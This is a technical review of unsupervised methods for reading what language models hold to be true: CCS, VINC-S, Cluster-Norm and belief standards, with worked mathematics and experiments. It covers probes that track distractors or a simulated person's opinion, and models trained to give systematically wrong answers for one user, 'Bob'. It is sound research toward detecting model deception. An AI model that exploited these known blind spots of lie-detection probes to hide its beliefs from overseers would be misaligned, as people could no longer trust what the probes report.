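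A probe can remain useful in a new context even if the best direction there is somewhat different. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined with "and" or "or", but they did better with "and". According to Adarsh and colleagues, the same study found that probes also transferred to questions about a given passage, and that more capable models had more consistent truth directions.

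The position of the reading still matters. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes with only two classes, true and false, did moderately well on the last token but worse when they used every token in the text. Probes with more than two classes did substantially better. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the wording fixed and changes which other statements count as true, either in a probe's training labels or in the prompt, then checks which judgements change.

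### Using several templates

The simplest remedy is to ask each question in several ways and combine the answers. If three templates are each 80% accurate and make unrelated errors, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, but only 80% if they all make the same errors. Real templates share many errors. Farquhar and colleagues found no systematic benefit from using several templates to train label-free probes, and on some datasets one template did slightly better. Even so, a researcher can use several templates to spot unreliable answers without labels, because an answer that changes with the wording shouldn't be relied on.

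Anyone who combines templates should apply mean normalization to each one separately, as Burns et al. and Farquhar et al. did. Suppose the difference between the "Yes" and "No" halves of a pair is a single number. The appended words contribute 4 to it with template A and 2 with template B, and the right answer adds 0.5 if it is Yes and subtracts 0.5 if it is No.

| Template | Right answer | Difference | After subtracting the overall average (3) | After subtracting the template's average |
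|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A | No | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | Yes | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | No | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The sign indicates the right answer when each template has its own average, but only which template the question used when there is one overall average. Using separate averages works only if each template has a batch of questions with a reasonably even mix of yes and no answers. It also removes only a template's average effect, so it can't help when a wording confuses the model on only some questions.

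### Rewarding agreement between paraphrases

A more ambitious approach is to look for a direction along which paraphrases get similar values. EleutherAI tried this with VINC-S, whose name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. Let $a_{ij}^+$ be the value of the "Yes" half of question $i$ in wording $j$, and $a_{ij}^-$ the value of the "No" half. The disagreement between paraphrases is

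$$V = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\text{Var}_j(a_{ij}^+) + \text{Var}_j(a_{ij}^-)\right]$$

It is zero if every wording of a question gives the same value. That alone isn't enough, because a direction along which nothing varies would also have zero disagreement. VINC-S therefore averages the values over the paraphrases of each question, giving $\bar{a}_i^+$ and $\bar{a}_i^-$, and maximizes

$$\alpha\left[\text{Var}(\bar{a}^+) + \text{Var}(\bar{a}^-)\right] - \beta V - 2\gamma\,\text{Cov}(\bar{a}^+, \bar{a}^-) + \delta S$$

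for a direction of length 1. The first term rewards variation between questions, the second penalises disagreement between paraphrases, and the third rewards opposite values for the two halves of a pair. $S$ is the variance between the average true and the average false example, which requires labels, and setting $\delta$ to zero removes it. The researcher chooses the four weights. As with the principal component, a standard matrix calculation finds the best direction without a random start.

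EleutherAI also removed information from the hidden states about which paraphrase and which half of the pair each state came from. It then averaged the probe's scores over all paraphrases of a question.

The results on the quirky models gave little evidence that the paraphrase term helps. Even the best settings did only slightly better than simpler methods. All the settings that rewarded variation and left out the term for opposite halves did about equally well, so the small gain can't be attributed to agreement between paraphrases. EleutherAI concludes that the paraphrase term "might be slightly useful". How EleutherAI combined scores had a large effect, and good performance often required taking the difference between the two halves. The experiment doesn't directly measure whether VINC-S reduces prompt sensitivity.

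EleutherAI suggests trying the paraphrase term again on more capable models, whose representations of a statement's meaning may depend less on its wording. The steep decline that Haller and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B does not support that idea so far, but they did not test VINC-S or any larger model.

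## When the probe tracks something other than the right answer

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is trained without labels showing which answers are correct, so it can find truth only if truth fits its conditions better than other properties do. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss does not favor truth over other properties, then built datasets on which CCS and simpler label-free methods found a different property. Later researchers tried to remove such competing properties and tested label-free methods on more realistic data, so far with limited success.

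### Any yes/no property can have the lowest loss

Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing a digit. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

For "Is 22+59=237?", this probe gives 1 to the "Yes" half and 0 to the "No" half. For "Are cats mammals?", it gives 0 and 1. Substituting these values into the two parts of the CCS loss gives

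$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\right]^2 = 0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0$$

The confidence loss is zero because, for every question, one of $h(q)$ and $1 - h(q)$ is 0. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's prediction is the average of $h(q)$ and $1 - (1 - h(q))$, which is $h(q)$. It therefore answers "Yes" to every question with a digit and "No" to every other question, with the lowest possible loss. This is the first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues. A real probe's outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so its loss can come very close to zero but not reach it.

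The second theorem is that for any probe and any set of answers a researcher might want, there is another probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss. The new probe replaces both probabilities with 1 minus themselves wherever the original gives an unwanted answer. Suppose the original gives 0.9 to the "Yes" half and 0.2 to the "No" half, so that its prediction is 0.85. The new probe gives 0.1 and 0.8, so its prediction is 0.15. The original values add up to 1.1 and the new ones to 0.9. Both sums are 0.1 away from 1, so the consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases.

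This theorem uses the symmetric confidence loss, which depends on the smallest distance from either value to 0 or 1. That distance is 0.1 before and after the change. The original confidence loss would change slightly, because the smaller value falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

A researcher can make this change for any subset of the questions. With 1,000 questions, there are $2^{1000}$ possible sets of answers, and for each set some probe has the same loss as the original. The sign ambiguity is the special case in which every answer changes.

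### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems allow a probe to assign any value to any text, but CCS uses a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a probe may be unable to compute a given property, and that training may not find the property even if the probe can compute it. A linear probe with more weights than training texts can usually fit almost any mix of answers to those texts, but this wouldn't help on new questions. A property can mislead CCS on new questions only if the two halves of a pair get opposite values along some direction in the hidden states.

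Several properties may have such a direction, in which case the one CCS finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. The theorems refute the argument that logical consistency is enough to identify truth. Experiments are needed to measure how often CCS finds truth in practice.

### Random words at the end of a prompt

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used prompts that asked whether a film review's sentiment was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of the prompts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The two prompts for each review ended in the same word, so one might end in "positive. Banana" and the other in "negative. Banana".

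On Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS, the top principal component and k-means fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The principal component and k-means instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews with high accuracy. The CCS result depended on the random start, and many of the 50 starts separated the two groups perfectly.

The model still represented the sentiment. In plots of the hidden states, the reviews formed groups by inserted word and, less clearly, by sentiment. A probe trained on labels also worked well, but its reported accuracy was for its training examples, which can overstate how well a probe works.

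On topic questions from DBpedia, however, the right answer remained the most prominent feature in Chinchilla, ahead of the inserted random word. The simpler methods still found the right answer, while CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the inserted word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, was also less affected by the inserted words, though CCS still found them from some starting points.

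### Alice's stated opinion

Examples in real datasets rarely end in "Banana", so the second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. The review came next, followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The prompt ended with "I think it is" and one of the two labels.

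At every layer tested in Chinchilla, all three label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. Stating her opinion once was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5, but in T5-FLAN-XXL the effect was clear only after several repetitions.

The result resembles the human simulator problem, in which a component trained to report the truth instead reports what a person would say. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the same word appears twice. The appended label agrees with Alice exactly when it repeats her word, such as "positive", so the experiment can't show whether the probe detects agreement or repetition.

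Having Alice express her opinion without using either label, for instance by saying she would happily watch the film again, could help to show whether the probe matches words or tracks her beliefs. The probe misses the sentiment in both cases, but a different prompt might avoid the word matching, whereas a probe that tracks a character's beliefs could keep doing so under many wordings.

### Alice's implied errors about companies

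The third experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. Each prompt contained three worked examples in which Alice chose between two topics for a short text. In the modified version, she gave the wrong answer whenever the text was about a company, and the prompt explained that she disliked capitalism. A fourth text followed, and one prompt in each pair ended with "Alice says 'Choice 1'" and the other with "Alice says 'Choice 2'".

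Half of the new texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign of each probe using only the other half, so a probe that was wrong about companies couldn't get credit by reversing its answers. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing relatively well on other topics. The principal component and k-means methods remained accurate on both companies and other topics.

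It is debatable whether those CCS probes were wrong. The complete text states what Alice says, and the examples show that she would choose the wrong topic for a company. A probe that tracked whether the complete text was true would therefore match her answer. The experiment shows that a label-free probe can track either of two reasonable meanings of "right", which is still a problem for anyone who wanted the actual topic.

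*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports that this result did not reproduce on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, a few CCS probes did no better than guessing on texts about companies, but none consistently gave Alice's answer. The models' outputs showed a different pattern, and the table gives their zero-shot accuracy on these texts.

| Model | Alice answers correctly | Alice errs about companies |
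|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% |

With the same misleading examples, the top principal component of Mistral-7B's hidden states classified every company text correctly, even though the model's output mostly gave Alice's answer. The paper suggests that Alice's bias is less prominent in small models than in Chinchilla, which has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways.

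### Why an inserted word need not cancel

It is surprising that "Banana" could mislead these methods, because the word appears in both halves of a pair, and subtracting one half from the other should remove whatever they share. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give 1 to both halves and so get the highest possible consistency loss.

The probe in the first theorem detects a combination of the label and the prompt's ending. It gives a high value to "positive" when the prompt ends in "Banana" and to "negative" when it ends in "Shed". This is an exclusive-or, because the value is high when exactly one of the statements "the label is negative" and "the ending is Banana" is true. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates, one each for the label, the ending and their combination.

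| End of the prompt | Label | Ending | Combination | After mean normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 | (0, 1, −1) |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 | (0, −1, 1) |

Mean normalization removes the label, and subtracting the second half of a pair from the first removes the ending, but the third coordinate, which combines the two, remains. The difference is (0, 0, 2) for every "Banana" pair and (0, 0, −2) for every "Shed" pair, so a probe on that coordinate separates them perfectly.

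A method that removed every combination of the label with another feature would remove the truth as well, because the right answer is itself such a combination. "Positive" is right when the review is favourable, and "negative" is right when it isn't.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* cites evidence that models have directions for at least one arbitrary combination, exclusive-or. In one of the cited experiments, short statements about cities began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half of them contained "not". A linear probe on Llama-2-13B could detect the exclusive-or of the name and the negation, even though this combination has no obvious use. It could still detect the combination after the averages for negated and unnegated statements were each subtracted, which hid the negation itself. When the model's weights were shuffled, the probe could still detect the name and the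 negation but not their combination, which suggests that the combination comes from training.

A model may not need to compute an exclusive-or deliberately for this to happen. It is enough that the label has a slightly different effect before "Banana" than before "Shed". Let $g_i$ be 1 for a "Banana" pair and −1 for a "Shed" pair, and let $r$ be the part of the label's effect that depends on the ending. The earlier formula for the difference between the two halves then becomes

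$$\phi(x_i^+) - \phi(x_i^-) = (w^+ - w^-) + g_i r + 2t_i v$$

Mean normalization removes $w^+ - w^-$ but leaves both $g_i r$ and $2t_i v$. If $r$ and $v$ are at right angles and both features are balanced, the top principal component follows the inserted word whenever $r$ is longer than $2v$. The two-template example in the previous section had the same problem, and normalizing each template separately solved it. The researcher can't do the same for an unknown distraction without knowing which prompts belong together.

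### Normalizing each cluster separately

Cluster-Norm tries to find these groups automatically. It has four steps:

1. Average the two hidden states of each pair. Since the halves have opposite answers, this should cancel most of the information about truth and leave what the halves share.
2. Sort the averages into clusters. The researchers used an algorithm called HDBSCAN, which doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
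3. Within each cluster, subtract the average of the first halves from each first half, and likewise for the second halves. Then rescale both sets to the same spread.
4. Train CCS or find the top principal component as usual.

If the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", the third step removes $g_i r$ because it is constant within each cluster. The truth term remains as long as the right answer varies within each cluster. For testing, the researchers went back to ordinary normalization because they wanted a probe that works on prompts outside the training clusters.

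The table gives accuracy in percent for Mistral-7B on film reviews, averaged over 50 fits.

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 77 | 77 |
| Top principal component | 51 | 68 |
| Top principal component with Cluster-Norm | 81 | 69 |
| Probe trained with labels | 94 | 85 |

Cluster-Norm recovered much of the lost accuracy when the distraction was a random word, and five other models gave broadly similar results. When the distraction was Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but made almost no difference to the principal component. On Phi-2, it made CCS worse in this experiment. Ordinary CCS also tracked Alice's opinion less often in these models than in Chinchilla. Most of the Mistral-7B probes that missed the sentiment had accuracy close to chance and did not predict her opinion.

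Cluster-Norm doesn't correct for wording that changes how the model evaluates a claim. On CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements, the top principal component was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% with an instruction to avoid common myths, with or without Cluster-Norm. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* also says that the method can't separate a model's knowledge from the knowledge of a character it simulates.

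Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable benefit from Cluster-Norm on mathematics problems where a professor endorsed one of two solutions. The professor's answer was a different number in each problem, so the prompts may not have clustered by which solution the professor endorsed.

### How many features behave like truth

Burns hoped that only a few features in a model would satisfy the consistency conditions. A researcher could then list those features and work out which one represented the model's own knowledge, so CCS wouldn't have to find the right one on the first try.

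Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Models can represent many features, and predicting text from the internet requires information about what different people believe. A model might therefore have separate features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. Further logical conditions would rule out features that track random words, but might not rule out those that track the opinions of a coherent character.

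This is an argument about what models are likely to contain, and the experiments don't count such features. The 20 probes described earlier, which were at right angles to each other, don't show how many there are either, because they may all have been detecting the same feature.

The number of candidate features also matters less than how they differ. If one feature tracks Alice's opinion and another tracks sentiment, a few labelled reviews on which Alice is wrong would be enough to tell them apart. But labels can't separate truth from expert consensus if the two differ only on questions that nobody can yet answer.

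### Stress tests on newer models

Canavan and colleagues tested whether label-free methods work on data that resemble the cases where people would need them. They argue that earlier evaluations were too easy because truth was usually the most prominent feature, about half the answers were right, and every question had an answer that the model could give. They built datasets that broke each of these conditions.

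The researchers used zero-shot scoring, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, CCS and the top principal component, all described in earlier sections, and added a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. This probe is an example of easy-to-hard generalization, in which a method learns from questions people can answer in the hope that it will also work on harder ones. They used versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

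### Features more prominent than truth

In the first test, the researchers used pairs of solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and asked whether the first solution was better than the second. They then gave one solution, chosen at random, a distracting feature. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had reached the same answer. In the others, the solution had extra punctuation or used a different tense.

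| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| Professor's answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Within 5 points of the original |
| Past or future tense | Within 2 points of the original |

Canavan and colleagues think the professor's answer did the most harm because it was the most prominent of the three features to the model. A professor's opinion, unlike an exclamation mark, is also normally evidence about which answer is right. But here the professor was right only half the time, so a method that followed the professor's answer would lose accuracy.

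The second test used LIAR, a set of political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning, so no feature had to be added. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched the leaning labels better for every method except combinations of many principal components.

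The results were similar on Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. Even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

These datasets are more realistic than prompts that end in "Banana" because the competing features were already in the text. But prominence may not explain the whole result on LIAR. An 8-billion-parameter model probably has little information about whether many of the political claims were accurate, while their leaning is often clear from the wording. The methods might follow leaning for that reason.

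### Why unbalanced answers weaken the signal

In the simplified model, the truth contributes $2t_i v$ to the difference between the halves of a pair, where $t_i$ is 1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". If a share $\pi$ of the right answers is "Yes", the average of $t_i$ is $2\pi - 1$. Mean normalization subtracts this average, so the remaining truth signal is $t_i - (2\pi - 1)$. Its variance is

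$$\text{Var}(t) = 1 - (2\pi - 1)^2 = 4\pi(1 - \pi)$$

The variance is 1 in a balanced dataset, but only 4 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0396 when 99% of the answers are "Yes".

| Share of "Yes" answers | Signal when "Yes" is right | Signal when "No" is right | Variance compared with balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.5 | −1.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.02 | −1.98 | 4% |
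| 100% | 0 | no such questions | 0% |

If 99% of the questions have the same answer, any unrelated feature with more than 4% of the variance truth has under an even split would replace truth as the top principal component. Almost all the questions also have a signal close to zero, so noise can easily reverse its sign. The few exceptions have a strong signal, but the method has no way to identify them as the ones that matter.

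The imbalance mainly interferes with finding the direction. Once the direction is known, subtracting the same average from every difference doesn't change the order of the scores, so a probe can still rank a rare malicious program above the harmless ones. A probe trained on separate labelled data avoids the problem because its direction doesn't come from the unbalanced set.

By this calculation, a training set with only correct or only incorrect solutions should lose the truth signal completely. The mathematics results fit this only in part. When every solution in the GSM8K training set was correct, CCS and the principal component did significantly worse than with a balanced set. But when every solution was incorrect, they did about as well or better, which surprised Canavan and colleagues.

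The reason may be that a model's evaluation of a solution is a matter of degree, though the study didn't test this. If the model evaluated some of the incorrect solutions as wrong and others as right, its evaluations would vary even though the correct label was the same for all of them. Its evaluations of correct solutions may have varied less.

In a more practical test, the researchers used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They tested how well the methods ranked malicious sequences above safe ones after training on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUC of 0.75. Its AUC was 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data.

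The 0.87 is impressive for a probe trained only on number comparisons, but the two classes also differed in who wrote the commands. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none of the commands in the malicious ones, so the high score could partly reflect differences in style.

### Questions with no right answer

A useful method should give uncertain scores to questions the model can't answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing GSM8K solutions with political value statements, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Correct solutions should get high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and value statements intermediate scores.

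They measured this with a relative confidence. If $G$ is the set of scores for mathematics and $P$ the set for politics, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, the measure is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \frac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

It approaches 1 if the mathematics scores are widely spread and the political scores are all close to the mathematics average. It is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

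Some methods had an AUC above 0.8 on the mathematics statements, but every method that didn't use the correct labels had a relative confidence below 0.6. If the political and mathematics scores have equal averages, a value of 0.6 means that the standard deviation of the political scores is still 82% as large as that of the mathematics scores. A user would see confident scores for both kinds of statement and couldn't tell which ones to ignore.

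This is partly because the CCS confidence loss penalises values near 0.5 for every training question, including those for which 0.5 would be the best answer. CCS also mistakenly separated the examples by dataset. The researchers concede that mixing school mathematics with political values is unrealistic and made this mistake easier. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the mathematics solutions well but was overconfident about politics.

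### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine many probes in case a single one tracked the wrong feature. They added up the scores of 128 or 256 random directions or principal components. The sign of each direction was ambiguous, so they added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the current total on at least half of the training examples.

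The second remedy was to use easy labelled data, again the number comparisons. One version trained a single probe on these labels and the CCS loss together. Another used the labels to weight the probes in an ensemble, in proportion to

$$e^{(\text{AUC} - 0.5)/0.1}$$

where the AUC is the probe's score on the easy questions. A probe with an AUC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5.

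Both remedies sometimes helped, as the principal-component ensembles did on LIAR, but neither worked reliably across the tests. As the theorems help explain, easy labels, unlike the CCS loss, can favour truth over a competing feature when the two give different answers on the labelled questions. But number comparisons don't mention professors or political parties, so they provide no examples where the truth and a professor's opinion differ. Easy questions that included such disagreements might work better, if the researcher knew which distractions to expect.

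These failures could go unnoticed, because people would use label-free methods where they have no correct answers to check against. A researcher can still run the "Banana" test in that case, by adding a random word or opinion to each prompt and checking whether the probe's answers follow it. This will catch a probe that tracks the addition, but not one that tracks a feature already in the data that nobody thought to test.

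## Tests of whether the reading is the model's belief

A probe can answer questions correctly by tracking what people would say, as the human simulator does, so accuracy alone doesn't show that it reads the model's belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, therefore adds three requirements to accuracy: coherence, uniformity and use.

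### Three standards besides accuracy

Coherence concerns how the readings for related statements fit together. If $P(A)$ is the reading for statement $A$, the readings should satisfy equations such as

$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$$

$$P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B)$$

CCS trains a probe to satisfy the first equation, but the probe's values for new pairs sometimes violated it. P(True) doesn't guarantee the first equation either, and ICM checks only for simple contradictions that the researcher specifies. None of these methods enforces the second equation, and CCS probes often transferred poorly from simple sentences to compound ones.

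A model's representation of truth is uniform if the model uses the same one for different subjects, such as cities, sums and film reviews. Uniformity comes in degrees. It matters because researchers can check a probe only on questions whose answers they know. If the model represents truth the same way everywhere, a probe that works on those questions should also work on others. The evidence so far is mixed. CCS probes transferred between most of the 2022 datasets, although Burns and colleagues computed new averages for each dataset. But adding a relevant passage to a prompt changed the direction in which true and false responses differed.

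The third standard, use, requires that the representation help to produce the model's behaviour. The margin between the logits for "Yes" and "No" meets this standard trivially, because it determines which word the model outputs. We don't know whether a probe on hidden states meets it until someone changes those states and observes the effect.

These standards assume that a belief is a representation inside the model. Many philosophical accounts of belief don't require one, and some require only a stable pattern of behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately depart from those accounts because they are looking for a single representation that a researcher could read.

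### Why coherence doesn't identify truth

Before proposing these standards, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined two existing methods, CCS and a supervised probe by Azaria and Mitchell. The experiments used LLaMA 30B, according to their summary post, *still no lie detector for llms*. Both methods failed to generalize in very basic ways. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that the methods are unlikely to succeed even if models do have beliefs.

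Part of the problem is that coherence is too easy to achieve. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* predicts that many structures in a model will approximately satisfy the coherence conditions that current probes use, even if researchers test a wider range of sentences. For example, the claims in a story set in a world where Paris is in Italy can be coherent with one another even though some of them are false.

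| Statement | Real world | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals. | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy. | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Italy. | 1 | 0 |
| Cats are mammals and Paris is in Italy. | 0 | 1 |
| Cats are mammals or Paris is in Italy. | 1 | 1 |

Both columns satisfy both equations. In the second equation, both sides equal 1 for the real world and 2 for the story. An average of coherent columns is also coherent, so a graded record of what people believe could also pass, as long as each person's beliefs are consistent.

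The second equation rules out some of the arbitrary properties that satisfied the CCS loss. If the probe detects digits and only $A$ contains one, then both "A and B" and "A or B" contain a digit, so the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. Adding logical tests can therefore eliminate a probe that tracks digits, but not one that tracks a consistent story or a consistent person. To eliminate those, a researcher needs cases where the story and the facts differ, or evidence about which representation the model uses.

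### What goes wrong on negated statements

A probe can also fail the first equation. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) cites Levinstein and Herrmann as showing that supervised probes fail to generalize across negations. For example, a probe trained on "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" might only learn to detect whether the city and the country match. It would then also give a high value to "Paris is not in France". Schouten and Bloem add that CCS failed in several of Levinstein and Herrmann's settings, possibly because it had learned some feature other than truth.

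Work by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) suggests that the training data are partly to blame. They found that models encode truth and polarity in a shared subspace, which is a small set of directions in the hidden states. In a simplified version, the hidden state is

$$h = c + t\,v + p\,u + t\,p\,w$$

Here $c$ is constant, $t$ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The product $tp$ is 1 if the claim would be true without "not" and −1 if it would be false.

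| Sentence | Truth $t$ | Polarity $p$ | Product $tp$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Italy. | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Italy. | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first two rows, $t$ and $tp$ are the same, so affirmative sentences can't teach a probe to tell $v$ from $w$. It may well settle on the sum, $v + w$. If the directions are at right angles, this probe's score, apart from a constant, is

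$$t\left(\lVert v \rVert^2 + p\,\lVert w \rVert^2\right)$$

The score has the right sign for every affirmative sentence but, if $w$ is longer than $v$, the wrong sign for every negated one. Training the probe on both kinds of sentence lets it isolate $v$.

Schouten and Bloem replicated the finding in Llama-2-7B with their eigenvalue method. They used four versions of each statement about a city, as in the table, and found three directions at right angles to each other. The first separated true sentences from false ones, whether or not they contained "not". The second separated sentences by whether the claim without "not" was true, and the third by polarity. These correspond to $v$, $w$ and $u$ respectively.

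This is a good reply to the negation failures, at least for simple sentences about cities. The structure of the data also helps to identify the truth direction, because only $t$ changes sign both when the researcher adds "not" and when the researcher swaps the right country for the wrong one. But the reply doesn't answer the argument about coherence, because negation still works in the story where Paris is in Italy.

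### Polarity-aware CCS

Sadiekh and colleagues built a diagnostic from the negation problem, which they call polarity-aware CCS. They trained an ordinary CCS probe and measured whether its readings for opposite statements were consistent with each other.

Their statements concern social groups and other sensitive subjects. Each pair has a safe statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and a harmful counterpart. The researchers appended "Yes" and "No" to both, which gives four readings. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the readings for the safe statement with "Yes" and with "No", and $r^+$ and $r^-$ the same for the harmful one. Agreeing with the safe statement should look like rejecting the harmful one, so $s^+$ should be close to $r^-$, and $s^-$ close to $r^+$. Polar Consistency measures the departure from this:

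$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s^+ - r^-)^2 + (s^- - r^+)^2\right] \cdot \text{sign}(s^+ - r^+) \cdot \text{sign}(r^- - s^-)$$

The result is negative if the "Yes" readings favour one statement and the "No" readings favour the other. Otherwise, values close to zero are best. The Contradiction Index measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

$$CI = s^+ r^+ + s^- r^-$$

Lower values are better. The table shows invented readings from the paper.

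| Case | $s^+$ | $s^-$ | $r^+$ | $r^-$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |

The first two rows have almost the same scores. This is appropriate for a test of coherence, but it means the scores don't show which statement the model favours. The scores can also look good when there is nothing to measure. For example, a probe that gives 0 to all four texts has a PC and a CI of 0. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore report accuracy as well.

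The tests covered 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One dataset used "not" to form every pair, and another also included pairs whose two statements were worded differently. The control replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, the two ordinary datasets differed by an average of 0.030 in PC and 0.073 in CI. Replacing "not" with "ttt" produced much larger differences, 0.274 in PC and 0.322 in CI. The word "not" appeared about equally often in safe and harmful statements, so detecting it wouldn't have helped the probe much. The readings evidently depended on how "not" changed the meaning of the sentence.

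The probes were often inaccurate, though. For the two ordinary datasets, accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the layers of models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of the layers of smaller models. Among the larger models' layers that did reach 75%, the median CI was 0.410. If the four readings agree perfectly, with $s^+ = r^- = a$ and $s^- = r^+ = 1 - a$, then

$$CI = 2a(1 - a)$$

A CI of 0.41 corresponds to $a \approx 0.71$, while a probe that always gives 0.5 gets a CI of 0.5. The typical reading was thus only moderately better than that constant probe. Models trained on instructions or on safety tasks had higher accuracy and lower CI than the others.

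Sadiekh and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of beliefs, but the labels concern harm and safety, not factual truth. A probe that detected whether a statement was hostile to a group would also respond to "not" and could score well on both measures.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

The quirky models mentioned earlier, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob, allow a different kind of test. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models at EleutherAI for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They wrote 12 datasets of two-choice questions and trained eight base models separately on each dataset.

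| Task | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Addition | A sum is right if its first digit is one too high |
| Capitals | The capital is the most populous city in the region |
| Does one text imply another? | Look for words such as "not" or "never" in the second text |
| Film and product sentiment | Look for words from a list of 2,000 positive ones |

For Alice, the model should call "22 + 59 = 81" true and "22 + 59 = 91" false. For Bob, it should do the reverse. It should call "22 + 59 = 237" false for both, so only sums on which Alice and Bob disagree show which of them a probe follows.

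The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the right answer and the model's output are normally the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. They then applied the probes to Bob's prompts, where the two differ. In the hardest version, they trained the probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap recovered:

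$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Every probe is scored against the correct answers. For hard questions, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The table gives the average share of the gap between floor and ceiling that was recovered.

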